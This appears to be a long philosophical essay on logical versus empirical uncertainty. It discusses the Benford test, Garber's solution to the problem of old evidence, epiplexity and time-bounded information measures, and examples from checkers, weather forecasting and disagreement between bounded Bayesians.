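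Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) turn this kind of judgment into a precise test in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*. Under Benford's law, the first digit in many collections of numbers is d with frequency log10(1 + 1/d), which for d = 1 is log10(2), or about 0.301. The law provably holds for the powers of 3. A number begins with 1 when the part of its base-10 logarithm after the decimal point is less than log10(2). The logarithm of 3^n is about 0.477n, and as n grows, the parts after the decimal point spread evenly between 0 and 1. Of the first twenty powers of 3, six begin with 1, from 19,683 to 1,162,261,467.

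The test uses a sequence of powers of 3. The first two numbers are 27 and 3^27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes. Garrabrant and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever know the third number's first digit. Without a way to compute that digit, the only reasonable credence that it is 1 seems to be log10(2), or about 0.301. An algorithm passes the Benford test if, within a limited running time, its credences that the first digit is 1 approach log10(2) along the sequence.

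A programmer could pass by writing log10(2) into the code, so the interesting problem is to find a general method that gets there without being told. It also has to be true that nothing better than log10(2) is available. Suppose that a fast program could pick out half the numbers in the sequence, and that 60% of those began with 1. Then 0.301 would be a poor credence for the numbers in that half. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore assume that the answers look like tosses of a biased coin to every fast program. More exactly, let a fast program W pick out some of the sentences, and look at the first m that it picks. The share of true ones must differ from the long-run frequency p by less than

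c × K(W) × √(log log m) / √m,

where K(W) is the length of W in bits and c is a constant. A real coin would almost certainly stay within such a limit. Nobody has proved that the huge powers of 3 do so, or even that they obey Benford's law, though any other sequence that grows fast enough and meets the condition would serve as well.

To set a credence in a sentence, the algorithm that passes searches for a short program that picks out a comparison class containing the sentence, then works out how often the members it has checked are true. It also searches for other programs that pick out part of the class with a clearly different frequency. If there is one, the class is a bad guide, so the algorithm prefers a simple class that nobody with the same computing time could usefully divide. The investor who wondered whether to compare Bankman with "people who offer such deals" or with his own past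 record also had to choose between comparison classes.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the method works for every sequence that meets their condition. They concede that it is far too slow to be practical, and that they did not try to bring its credences into line with the probability axioms as computing power increases. The guarantee also covers only the limit of the sequence, so an algorithm could give ridiculous answers about the first billion numbers and still satisfy it. But the result does show that there is a standard for credences about settled facts, one that a coherent reasoner who is certain about arithmetic would not share. For a reasoner who can't compute the digit, 0.301 is right because no pattern they could find in the time available would support a better forecast.

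### Savage, Hacking and Good

The statistician Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern Bayesianism, raised this problem with his own theory in 1967. Someone who has to bet on a remote digit of pi must compute the digit to follow the theory fully, even if the computation costs more than they could win. Following the theory can therefore be wasteful, and Savage didn't know how to amend it.

Ian Hacking replied in the same volume of the journal *Philosophy of Science*. He proposed changing which situations count as possible in the argument about bets. A situation is personally possible for someone if they haven't ruled it out by looking or by reasoning. Accepting a bet that loses in every logically possible situation is not necessarily foolish, because the person may have no way of seeing that it loses. Similarly, someone who has lifted the cup can take money with certainty from a person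 who gives heads a probability of 0.5, and nobody concludes that 0.5 was irrational. On Hacking's view, a person makes a mistake only if they accept bets that lose in every situation they still regard as possible.

This makes 0.1 an acceptable credence that the digit is 7, but some combinations of credences are still mistakes. Anyone who knows that 7 is odd has ruled out the digit being 7 and not odd, so they must be at least as confident that the digit is odd as that it is 7. If they give 0.1 to its being 7 and 0.05 to its being odd, they can lose money on bets that they know enough to recognize as bad.

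The relaxed rule constrains the credence of anyone who has worked out a logical truth. A logic teacher who has checked a formula many times and still gives it 0.5 has broken the rule, even though a beginner with the same credence has not. This answers some critics' objection that the rule requires nothing because any logical truth might be one that somebody hasn't worked out.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed that probabilities can change through thinking alone. He called such probabilities "evolving" and later "dynamic". Examples are a person's credence that a particular hundred-digit number is prime and a chess player's credence that a position is won. On this view, reasoners should work towards coherence, but at any given moment they need only be as coherent as they can manage.

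Garber writes in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) that Good suggested the idea in several places without developing it systematically. Garber therefore states a rule for him. When people discover that a hypothesis entails some evidence, they should become certain of the evidence given the hypothesis and restore coherence elsewhere as well as they can. Garber objects that this leaves far too much open. Suppose a scientist gives the hypothesis a credence of 0.4 and the hypothesis together with the evidence 0.3, then proves that the hypothesis entails the evidence. The two credences must now be equal, and the rule allows at least three ways to make them so. The scientist could lower the first to 0.3, which counts against the hypothesis, raise the second to 0.4, which leaves the hypothesis as probable as before, or raise both to 0.5, which counts in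 its favor.

### Mercury and the problem of old evidence

A famous example of a discovered consequence concerns Mercury's orbit. The orbit is an ellipse, and its perihelion, the point closest to the Sun, slowly moves round. The pull of the other planets accounts for most of this movement, but nineteenth-century astronomers found a remainder they couldn't explain, now put at about 43 arcseconds a century. An arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree, so at that rate the perihelion would take about three million years to go once round the Sun.

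In November 1915 Albert Einstein derived the missing movement of Mercury's orbit from his new theory of gravity. The theory implies that the orbit turns by about an extra tenth of an arcsecond each time Mercury goes around the Sun. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds per century. This result greatly increased Einstein's confidence in the theory, even though he had learned nothing new about Mercury. Astronomers had known about the discrepancy for more than half a century.

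The philosopher Clark Glymour argued in 1980 that Bayes' rule can't account for this. Call the theory T and the movement of the perihelion E. In 1915 everybody concerned was already certain of E, so its credence was 1, and so was its credence given T. Bayes' rule then gives

credence in T given E = (credence in T × 1) / 1 = credence in T.

According to the formula, old evidence can never raise the credence in a new theory. But scientists regularly appeal to old evidence. Glymour's other examples are Copernicus, who relied on observations made over thousands of years, and Isaac Newton, who argued for universal gravitation from Johannes Kepler's established laws of planetary motion.

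One reply is that if Einstein had never heard of Mercury's perihelion, learning about it would have raised his confidence in a theory that predicted it. Garber accepts that something like this may explain why physicists today still call the perihelion good evidence, even though it no longer raises their confidence. But Einstein's confidence actually rose in 1915, and what would have happened in other circumstances doesn't explain that rise.

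Garber's own diagnosis is that Einstein learned a logical fact, that T entails E. An ideal reasoner would have seen this on first considering T, and their initial credence would have taken it into account. Old evidence is a problem for Bayesians because they assume logical omniscience. Garber also thinks it absurd to treat logical ignorance as a fault when empirical ignorance isn't one. It is no more irrational, he argues, to be unable to name the smallest prime above one million than to be unable to say how many volumes the Library of Congress holds. (The prime is 1,000,003.)

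David Corfield, replying to Yuan's post, gives a simple mathematical version of the Mercury case. Someone has worked out a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its top cut off, and is 50% sure of it. Let R and r be the radii of the two circular ends and h the height. The correct formula is π(R + r)√((R − r)² + h²). A friend suggests setting h to zero, which flattens the cone into a ring, and the formula gives π(R² − r²), the right area. The person has known the area of a ring for years, but hadn't known that the formula would produce it. Suppose that before the check they gave a probability of 0.1 to the formula being wrong and still passing. Their credence in the formula should rise to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.83.

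In Garber's version, Good's approach produces no such rise. Einstein was already certain of E, so he was also certain of E given T. Under the rule, he had to set that credence to 1, but it was 1 before he started the calculation. Garber regards this as the most serious fault in the approach.

### Treating an entailment as a sentence with its own credence

Corfield's calculation requires a credence in a mathematical fact, and the probability axioms seem to rule that out. Garber avoids this conflict by using a smaller language. Some Bayesians want to build what he calls a "scientific robot", with credences in everything scientists might ever need to say. Garber thinks nobody could build one. He recommends a "hand-held calculator" instead, which contains only the sentences relevant to the problem at hand.

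For Mercury, the three such sentences are T, E and "T entails E". The calculator treats each as a single unit with no internal structure. Scientists still use the sentences' meanings to set the initial credences. But for coherence, the possible situations are all the ways of assigning true or false to the three units. "T entails E" is false in some of these situations even if the entailment holds, so a credence of 0.4 in it can't lead to a loss in every possible situation.

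Garber adds one rule to connect the third sentence to the others. Anyone certain of T and of "T entails E" must also be certain of E. He then proves that a reasoner who follows this rule can still give almost any entailment a credence strictly between 0 and 1.

The table below gives the credences in Garber's numerical example, applied to Mercury. It leaves out the situations in which E is false, which have credence 0 because E is certain.

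| | T entails E | T doesn't entail E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| T is true | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| T is false | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

Before the calculation, Einstein's credence in T is 0.4. He then discovers the entailment, which leaves only the first column, so his new credence in T is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. He uses Bayes' rule in the ordinary way, with the entailment in place of an observation. The entailment counts in favour of T because he thought it much more likely if T was true (0.3/0.4 = 0.75) than if T was false (0.1/0.6, or about 0.17).

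The device also distinguishes discoveries from hypotheses tailored to fit the evidence. Suppose somebody had invented a theory in order to produce 43 arcseconds. They would have been certain from the start that it did, so the second column would have been empty and they would have had nothing to learn. Garber thinks this is the right result, because the inventor had already allowed for the evidence when setting the initial credence. Einstein, by contrast, had good reason to be unsure what the new version of his theory would give, because in 1913 he had calculated a movement of only about 18 arcseconds from an earlier version.

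Garber chose the table's figures to prove that a rise is possible, and Einstein never wrote down these credences. Other figures make the discovery lower the credence in T. If the first row of the table is 0.05 and 0.35 and the second is 0.35 and 0.25, the initial credences in T and in the entailment are both still 0.4, but learning of the entailment cuts the credence in T to 0.125. These figures are just as coherent, and they obey Garber's extra rule. Garber admits in a note that he couldn't find any illuminating description of when discovering an entailment ought to raise the credence in a theory.

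Garber's constraints on entailment are very weak. They allow someone to be certain that A entails B and that B entails C, yet doubt that A entails C. The extra rule would hold even if "A entails B" meant "A and B". Garber lists further rules one could add, but warns that each limits the reasoner's freedom and leads back towards omniscience.

Garber's reasoner must also be certain of every tautology, which is a sentence that is true under all assignments of true and false to its parts. Garber says this is "a far cry from logical omniscience", since most of the logic that scientists care about is of another kind. But tautologies can be very hard to recognise. The simplest method is to write out a table with one row for each assignment, which takes eight rows for three basic sentences and about 10^30 for a hundred. A bounded reasoner can easily have a hundred beliefs, so even Garber's weaker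 requirement is still impossible for people to meet. The calculator example doesn't show this difficulty because its language is kept small.

Glymour responded that the account might be correct and still miss what is interesting. He thought Mercury is evidence for general relativity because of a structural connection between the two, which scientists can agree about even if they disagree about the theory. On his view, changes in anyone's credence are at best a side effect. Garber replies that we also need to know how much a connection should matter, because with suitable extra assumptions one can connect almost any evidence to almost any hypothesis. He seems right, but his own framework leaves the answer almost entirely to the initial credences. A method like the one that passes the Benford test could help set those credences, by basing a credence in an unproved entailment on how often similar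 claims have turned out to be true.

### Later replies

Garber's paper appeared together with *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, which its author, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, presents as an addition to Garber's treatment of old evidence. In much of the later work, writers keep Garber's central idea and try to explain more fully when the discovery should raise a credence.

Strict entailment is too demanding for most ordinary hypotheses. Suppose an investor has known for years that Bankman refuses to say which shares he buys, then realises that a man running a Ponzi scheme would have few or no shares to name. The refusal now makes her more suspicious, though the Ponzi hypothesis doesn't entail it, since a fraudster could invent a list. In 2015 Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson, and separately Jan Sprenger, proposed solutions that also apply to looser kinds of explanation.

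Hartmann and Fitelson consider whether the theory explains the evidence and whether its main rival does. For Mercury, the rival might be Newton's theory with an unseen planet close to the Sun, which nineteenth-century astronomers searched for. Suppose a scientist's credence in Einstein's theory would be 0.8 if only that theory explained the perihelion, 0.5 if both did, 0.4 if neither did and 0.1 if only the rival did. If the scientist learns that Einstein's theory explains the perihelion, their credence must be between 0.5 and 0.8. If they learn that it doesn't, their credence must be between 0.1 and 0.4. Learning that it does therefore raises their credence, however likely they think it is that the rival explains the perihelion.

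This removes much of the arbitrariness in Garber's table, because scientists can often rank the four cases without exact numbers. But the result depends almost entirely on the ranking. Somebody who doubts that explaining old evidence should count in a theory's favour will also doubt that the first two cases deserve more credence than the last two. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that the solutions of 2015 are either unsound or insufficiently motivated. The second charge seems fair if the aim is to convince such a doubter. But the solutions are enough for someone who already thinks that Einstein was right to be encouraged and only wants to know whether a Bayesian can agree.

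Richard Pettigrew extends Hacking's idea of personal possibility to learning. On his account, all learning rules out situations that a person had regarded as possible, whether they learn by looking under a cup or by finishing a proof. Suppose someone considers three sentences A, B and C, and hasn't noticed that C is a complicated way of writing "A or B". At first, none of the eight ways of assigning true and false to the sentences is ruled out, so even a lower credence in C than in A is acceptable. Once the person sees what C means, only four assignments remain, and their credence in C must be at least as high as their credence in A. If they later learn that A and B can't both be true, three remain, and their credence in C must equal the sum of their credences in A and B.

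The person didn't have a credence in the sentence "C means A or B" before discovering that it was true, so Garber's device wouldn't apply. But ruling out situations isn't enough for the Mercury case. Einstein was certain of E, so he already gave a credence of 0 to the situation in which T is true and E is false. He needed a separate credence in the claim that T entails E. Pettigrew concludes that a theory of logical learning must allow for both kinds of case.

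He also uses Good's theorem about the value of information to determine when logical ignorance deserves criticism. Suppose a bet like Savage's pays 10 dollars for naming a distant digit of pi. A guess is worth 1 dollar on average and knowing the digit is worth 10, so the computation is worth up to 9 dollars. Guessing is therefore a mistake if the computation costs 2 dollars, but sensible if it costs 50. Computation costs an ideal reasoner nothing, so ignorance of the digit would always be a fault. This seems to be the right answer to Savage, although a limited reasoner may find it hard to estimate the cost of a calculation in advance.

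Schwarz doubts that adding impossible situations describes what goes wrong when people miss a consequence. He imagines a poor chess player who makes a move that allows checkmate in two. A friend can explain the mistake by pointing out where the bishop can go, which two replies are then available, and how each leads to mate. The player already knew all of these facts, and Schwarz calls the problem "one of access, not ignorance". If the mistake consists in giving some credence to a situation in which the move is safe, it's hard to say what that situation is like. It isn't one in which the bishop can't move, because the player knew that it could.

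A defender of Hacking or Garber can answer that the impossible situations are only a bookkeeping device, and that nobody has to picture one to give "this move is safe" a credence of 0.9. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it ignores how many facts a bounded reasoner has to combine. The chess player could have combined two or three of the facts without help and failed because there were seven or eight. An approach that goes back to David Lewis in 1982 divides a person's knowledge into fragments that they don't always put together. Schwarz finds this more promising, but says the versions he knows don't explain why the number of facts makes such a difference. He thinks a better theory would describe how people store information and convert it into the form a decision requires. He isn't sure that a simple theory of this kind exists, since a person may miss a consequence for many unrelated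 reasons.

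## The argument that most real uncertainty is logical

A chess player who overlooks a mate in two has every fact needed to see it. The commenter on Yudkowsky's dialogue thought that almost all the uncertainty that matters is like this. On this view, an investor who wonders about Bernie Bankman is uncertain mostly because they haven't worked out what follows from facts they already have. This is a claim about how much uncertainty is logical rather than empirical, and the commenter offered little support for it beyond the remark that limited minds can't run Solomonoff's programs. That remark can be expanded into an argument with four premises.

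1. Once somebody has chosen a universal machine and written down the data, Solomonoff's posterior, and so the forecast of the next observation, is a mathematical fact.
2. A bounded reasoner can't compute that forecast.
3. Unlimited thought would remove the bounded reasoner's doubt about what the forecast is, so this doubt is logical.
4. This doubt is larger than the doubt an ideal reasoner would still have about the world after computing the forecast.

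If all four are true, most of a bounded reasoner's uncertainty is logical.

Premise 1 follows from the definition of the universal prior, and premise 2 from the halting problem. For premise 3, *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game from the outside and can hold every possible game in his head. He may not know which game he is playing, but he always knows how a given game would respond to a given series of button presses. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to understand, so she is smaller than it and can't store even one accurate, detailed model of it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Embedded World-Models* adds the extreme case of an agent who knows the true laws of physics and the exact starting state of the universe, but can work out the consequences only very roughly. This agent has no empirical uncertainty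 but is still unsure about most of what will happen.

The first three premises are true, but they prove very little, because they also hold for a fair coin. The ideal forecast for the next toss is a mathematical fact, perhaps 0.5003 after a short run of tosses, and a bounded reasoner may not know the last few digits. That logical uncertainty is tiny compared with the uncertainty about how the coin will land, which the ideal reasoner shares. The argument therefore depends on premise 4, which is a claim about how large the logical uncertainty is and needs evidence.

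### A measure in bits

Log loss makes it possible to compare the sizes. Give an ideal reasoner and a bounded reasoner the same data and let them forecast the same events. The ideal reasoner's loss remains after unlimited thought, so it measures the empirical part of the uncertainty. The bounded reasoner's excess loss measures the logical part:

bounded reasoner's loss = ideal reasoner's loss (empirical part) + excess loss (logical part)

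Suppose the ideal reasoner gives rain tomorrow a credence of 0.9 and the bounded reasoner gives it 0.5. If it rains, they lose 0.15 bits and 1 bit, so the logical part is 0.85 bits. If it stays dry, the ideal reasoner loses 3.32 bits and the bounded reasoner loses 1, so the logical part is negative. An amount of uncertainty can't be negative, so the split makes sense only for averages. The expected losses, calculated from the ideal reasoner's credences, are 0.47 bits and 1 bit, so the logical part is 0.53 bits. The expected difference is never negative, whatever the two credences are.

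The measure doesn't distinguish between incapacity and laziness. Someone who could have found the right credence in a minute but didn't bother has the same excess as someone who would have needed a thousand years. The measure also assumes that both reasoners have the same data. If the bounded reasoner has forgotten some of it, part of the excess comes from poor memory rather than unfinished reasoning.

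### A million generated bits and a million coin tosses

Computers often need digits that look random, and they usually produce them by calculation. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer one. One design encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. Cryptographers call a generator secure if no feasible calculation can distinguish its output from coin tosses or, equivalently, if no feasible method can predict the next bit noticeably better than guessing.

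Suppose a secure generator takes about 1,000 bits of code and prints a million bits from a random 128-bit seed. The code and seed together make a program of about 1,128 bits that prints the whole output. The universal prior therefore gives the output a probability of at least 2^(−1,128), so the ideal reasoner's total log loss is at most about 1,128 bits. A bounded reasoner can do no better than to give each bit a probability of one half, for a total loss of 1,000,000 bits. Logical uncertainty therefore accounts for about 998,900 bits, or 99.9%, of the bounded reasoner's loss.

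The ideal reasoner does so well because it eliminates every seed inconsistent with the output. If it already knows the generator's code, each new bit rules out about half the remaining wrong seeds. After 150 bits, the chance that any wrong seed survives is about one in four million, and the ideal reasoner can forecast the rest almost with certainty. A bounded reasoner who knows the code can't feasibly search this way, because there are about 3.4 × 10^38 seeds, and a machine that tested a trillion of them every second would need about 10^19 years. An ordinary laptop could run the correct program and print the million bits in a moment, so the difficulty is in finding that program.

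Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, prove a general result of this kind. Suppose a secure generator turns k random bits into n bits, and let ε be the small advantage that a feasible test might have in telling the output from coin tosses. They consider forecasters that run in polynomial time, which means that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the seed. The expected loss of the best short program of this kind is more than

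n − 2 − nε bits,

whereas a forecaster with unlimited computation who knows the generator expects to lose only k. If n is a million and ε is one in a billion, the limited forecaster loses at least 999,997 bits. (The theorem is about what happens as seeds get longer, so it doesn't strictly apply to one generator with a 128-bit seed.)

The theorem and the example both assume that secure generators exist, which nobody has proved. They exist only if one-way functions do, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Proving that such functions exist would also settle whether P equals NP, a famous open problem in computer science. If somebody finds a quick way to predict a particular generator, anyone who knows it will lose far less than a million bits on that generator's output. So even in the best example for premise 4, the size of the logical part is only conjectured.

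If a million tosses of a fair coin take the place of the generator, the bounded reasoner again gives each result a probability of one half and loses exactly 1,000,000 bits. The ideal reasoner should expect to do slightly worse, because at first it gives some weight to programs that predict patterns in the tosses. The logical part is therefore close to zero.

The bounded reasoner makes the same forecasts and has the same losses in both cases. No test it could carry out would distinguish the two records, yet its uncertainty is 99.9% logical in one case and almost entirely empirical in the other. People can't find out how much of their own uncertainty is logical just by examining their track records.

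### Information for observers with limited computation

Claude Shannon's information theory assumes that observers have unlimited computation. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption. It defines the V-entropy of an unknown quantity as the lowest expected log loss that an observer can achieve using a given family V of forecasting methods. If V includes every possible method, the V-entropy equals Shannon's entropy. With a smaller family, it is equal or higher. The gap between the two corresponds to the logical part of the observer's uncertainty, and Shannon's entropy to the empirical part.

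The usable information that X provides about Y is then

V-entropy of Y without X − V-entropy of Y with X.

Suppose an enemy will attack at dawn or at dusk, with equal probability, and a spy intercepts an encrypted order that says which. The spy knows the public key, so with unlimited computation they could recover the text. The encrypted order therefore provides 1 bit about the attack by Shannon's measure, as the plain text would. But if V contains only the methods of someone who can read plain text, the encrypted order provides almost no usable information and the decrypted order provides 1 bit. Xu and colleagues conclude that computation can create usable information. It can't create Shannon information, since processing a message never increases the Shannon information it provides about something else.

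The amount of usable information depends heavily on the choice of V. If V contains every fast method, it includes one that has the secret key built in and decrypts the order immediately. The encrypted order then provides a full bit of usable information, even though the spy has no hope of finding that method. Finzi and colleagues make a related criticism, that V-entropy limits the time a method may take to run but not the time needed to find it. In their experiments, they therefore set a single limit that covers both training a model and using it.

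Their own definition takes all the programs that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit, and picks the one with the lowest value of

length of the program + expected log loss of the program.

The expected log loss of this program is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how random the data look to the observer. The program's length is the epiplexity, which measures how much structure the observer can extract. A secure generator's output has nearly maximal time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

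Finzi and colleagues tested these ideas on elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, that change in steps. A fixed rule, one of 256 possible, sets each cell's next value from its present value and those of its two neighbours. Under rule 30, for example, the row 0001000 becomes 0011100 and then 0110010. They trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps, given its starting state. The starting state and the rule determine the answer, so an ideal reasoner that had identified the rule would have zero prediction loss.

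The models quickly learned to predict rule 15, which produces simple repeating patterns. They made no progress on rule 30, and they improved slowly on rule 54 with more computation. The three programs are almost equally short and take the same number of steps to run. So neither a program's length nor its running time shows how much logical uncertainty a bounded reasoner will have about its output.

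Another experiment combined the two kinds of uncertainty. The researchers ran rule 30 for only 4 steps on 32 cells and hid some of the starting cells from the models. With h cells hidden, the models' loss eventually fell to h bits per row, the loss that remains for anyone who can't see those cells. The computation needed to reach that level grew exponentially with h, as it would if the models had to try all 2^h ways of filling the gaps. Until the loss reached that level, it also included a logical part that more computation could remove. The researchers could measure both parts, which is rarely possible, because they built the source and knew exactly what they had hidden.

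Limited computation can also make longer hypotheses useful. Rule 54 produces patterns that travel along the row and collide in regular ways. A model that doesn't have enough computation to simulate every step can still predict a good deal if it learns the types of pattern and what happens when they collide. In the experiments, the epiplexity of models that predicted the final row directly rose at first as they got more computation. Above a certain amount of computation, models that worked through the intermediate steps did better, and the epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think these models had probably found the short exact rule. The Ponzi hypothesis seems to help investors in the same way as learning the patterns helps a model with limited computation.

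These measures depend on what the observer already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, considers a simulator that generates imaginary financial crises. A risk model can learn a lot from the simulated prices if it has to discover the patterns in them. If the model is given the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the same prices can fall sharply.

### Chess and checkers

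Chess seems to fit the commenter's claim well. Both players can see the whole board, and the rules determine whether White can force a win. An ideal reasoner would know the answer, so any doubt about it is logical. Nobody has solved chess, which has somewhere between 10^40 and 10^50 positions.

Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, answered the same question for checkers, which has about 5 × 10^20 positions. If neither player makes a mistake, the game is a draw. The researchers found the result of every position with one piece on the board, used those results to solve positions with two pieces, and continued up to ten, which gave them a database of 39 trillion positions. They also searched forward from the opening moves until the lines of play reached the database. To prove that a player can hold a draw, the search needs only one good reply to each of the opponent's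 moves, so it could skip most positions. It took about 10^14 calculations. The project began in 1989 and used more than 200 processors at its peak in 1992.

Nobody learned a new fact about the rules or the board during those 18 years, so the doubt that the proof removed was logical. But there wasn't much doubt to remove, because grandmasters had expected a draw for decades. Someone who gave a draw a credence of 0.95 had a loss of only 0.07 bits when the result came out. The amount of computation needed to answer a question is a poor guide to how uncertain people are about the answer, and premise 4 is about uncertainty. (Most individual positions are still unsolved, since the proof only gives a strategy from the start of the game.)

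People who follow chess rarely ask what perfect players would do. They want to know who will win tonight, which depends on how well the players slept and which openings they have prepared. An ideal reasoner with a spectator's evidence would also be unsure who will win.

### Weather

Weather forecasts involve both kinds of uncertainty. Some of the uncertainty about tomorrow's weather is logical, because no computer can solve the equations of the atmosphere in full detail. The measurements also don't give the exact state of the air everywhere, even though the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts takes in about 800 million observations a day, according to its *Reanalysis*. Small gaps matter because the atmosphere is chaotic, so small differences grow quickly.

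More computation can't remove this uncertainty, as a simple example shows. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it at every step, and drop the whole-number part. In binary, each step deletes the first digit after the point. Someone who has measured the starting number to 20 binary digits knows whether each of the first 20 numbers is below one half. After that they have no idea, even with unlimited computation. Each additional digit they measure lets them predict one more step.

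To measure the logical part, we would need to compare better and worse calculations from the same observations. Two of ECMWF's reconstructions of past weather come close to allowing this. ERA5 uses the forecasting system of 2016, and its predecessor, ERA-Interim, uses one about ten years older. When researchers made forecasts for past dates from both, those from ERA5 stayed accurate for up to a day longer. Some of the gain comes from observations that ERA-Interim could not use, but a large part probably comes from better calculation, because ERA5 also has better physics, a finer grid and better methods of fitting the model to the observations.

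More recent gains are harder to interpret because the weather is easier to predict in some years. ECMWF therefore uses forecasts from ERA5 as a fixed reference. An easy year should improve these forecasts too, so a gain relative to them reflects a change in the current system. In October 2025, ECMWF's Technical Advisory Committee noted a large gain of this kind from the Cycle 49r1 upgrade, introduced in November 2024.

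*Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports the upgrade's effect on a score that compares the whole range of forecast values with what happened. For northern winter temperatures near the ground, the score improved by 11% one day ahead and by 2% ten days ahead. For wind speeds, it improved by 12% and 6%. Over the year, the average error of six-day forecasts of the large-scale flow fell to its lowest so far in both hemispheres.

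Some of this came from new data, such as updated vegetation maps. Some came from temperature reports from weather stations that the previous version had not used in its main analysis of the atmosphere. How to classify the second source is debatable. An ideal reasoner who had the reports would have used them from the start, so failing to use them counts as logical uncertainty for the forecasters who had them.

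Forecasters have thus removed some logical uncertainty about the weather, gaining up to a day of accuracy in the comparison with ERA-Interim. The smaller gains at ten days could mean that chaos makes long-range uncertainty mostly empirical, or that nobody has yet found the right improvements. Nobody knows how much more an ideal reasoner could get out of 800 million observations a day, so the weather doesn't clearly support or refute premise 4.

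### A face-down card and a lost key

Suppose a dealer shuffles a pack of cards thoroughly in another room and puts one face down on the table. A player should give each card a credence of 1/52, which means an expected loss of 5.7 bits. An ideal reasoner with the player's evidence could hardly do better. The uncertainty is almost entirely empirical, and turning the card over would remove it.

In an online casino, the answer can be the opposite. Suppose a known program shuffles the pack using a secure pseudorandom generator with a 128-bit seed. There are about 2^226 ways to order 52 cards but only 2^128 seeds, so once the player has seen one whole pack dealt, almost certainly only one seed fits the order they saw. An ideal reasoner would then know every card in every later shuffle. A human player should still give each card a probability of 1/52, but their uncertainty is now logical.

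But the player can remove this uncertainty without doing any logic. Clicking on the card reveals in a second what might take 10^19 years to compute. Learning the 128-bit seed would be even better, and would reduce the loss of a player who watched a million generated bits by almost a million bits. An observation can be extremely valuable to a bounded reasoner even though an ideal reasoner would learn nothing new from it. So if most uncertainty is logical, it doesn't follow that people should spend less time looking and more time thinking.

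Lost keys are harder to classify. If a key fell through a hole in someone's pocket without their noticing, its location is a missing fact. But perhaps they put it on a shelf while talking on the phone, and the image of the shelf reached their eyes. An ideal reasoner with a complete record of everything they have seen could find the key. The person can't, because they never stored the image or can't retrieve it. Their uncertainty is logical if "the evidence at hand" means everything they have ever observed, but not if it means only what they can remember. Solomonoff's method uses the complete record, so more uncertainty counts as logical than under the everyday meaning of evidence.

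### Disagreement between imperfect Bayesians

The economist Robin Hanson reached a conclusion similar to the commenter's by studying disagreement. His work builds on a theorem that Robert Aumann published in 1976. As Aaronson summarises it in *The Complexity of Agreement*, honest, rational Bayesians who start with the same prior can't "agree to disagree". If each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, their opinions must be equal, because each treats the other's opinion as evidence. Aaronson proves that such reasoners can reach agreement in a conversation of reasonable length, with efficient calculations.

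People still disagree after long conversations, and different information doesn't seem to explain it. Hanson (2003), in *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*, studies two agents who want to be Bayesians with a common prior but can't do all the computation this requires. He assumes they agree that their estimates satisfy certain easily checked consistency conditions. He proves that they can then agree to disagree about a quantity only if they also agree to disagree, to a similar degree, about an average error.

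Suppose Ann thinks a fund is worth 60 million dollars and Bob thinks it is worth 100 million. Each knows the other's estimate, and neither changes their mind. If Bob thought Ann reasoned perfectly, he would take her low figure as a sign that she had seen something he hadn't. He keeps his own figure because he thinks her estimates are generally too low. Her average error over all the situations she might be in doesn't depend on which one she is actually in, so unlimited computation could settle how large it is, but no fact about the fund could. In 1997, in *Re: Opinions as Evidence*, Hanson gave an earlier version the blunter title "Disagreements are about Computation, Not Information".

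The result depends on the common prior. Two ideal reasoners who use Solomonoff's method with different universal machines have different priors, so they can disagree without either making a mistake. People may differ in the same way, because evolution and upbringing gave them different starting assumptions. *Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) reviews the literature on whether it is rational to keep such differences, which is a separate dispute.

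Even people with a common prior can be very uncertain without disagreeing, and Hanson's theorem is only about disagreement. Two players who look at the back of the same card both give it a 1/52 chance of being the queen of hearts. Neither suspects the other of an error, but both have 5.7 bits of empirical uncertainty about which card it is. Instead of the commenter's claim, the theorem supports the narrower one that when people with a common prior know each other's opinions and still disagree, they disagree about something that computation could settle.

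### Objections to the claim about size

Many everyday questions depend on facts we don't have. A woman waiting for a blood test result can't deduce it from what she knows, and a man wondering whether his sister has left the house needs to phone her to find out. Even the question about the fund depends on a missing fact, since investors haven't seen Bankman's bank statements.

A defender of the commenter can reply that people underestimate how much an ideal reasoner would get from their evidence, and sometimes they do. In 2000, the analyst Harry Markopolos told American regulators that Bernard Madoff's fund was probably a fraud, largely because its reported returns did not make sense for the strategy it described. Madoff carried on until December 2008. Many other professionals had access to the same figures, so their uncertainty about the fund seems to have been largely logical.

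But one striking case doesn't show that most cases are like it. Suppose an investor has a credence of 0.6 that Bankman is a crook, and Bankman is one. The investor then loses 0.74 bits. If an ideal reasoner with the same evidence would have a credence of 0.99, 98% of that loss comes from logical uncertainty. If the ideal credence is only 0.7, about 30% does. Whether the commenter is right about the fund therefore depends on the ideal credence, which nobody can compute.

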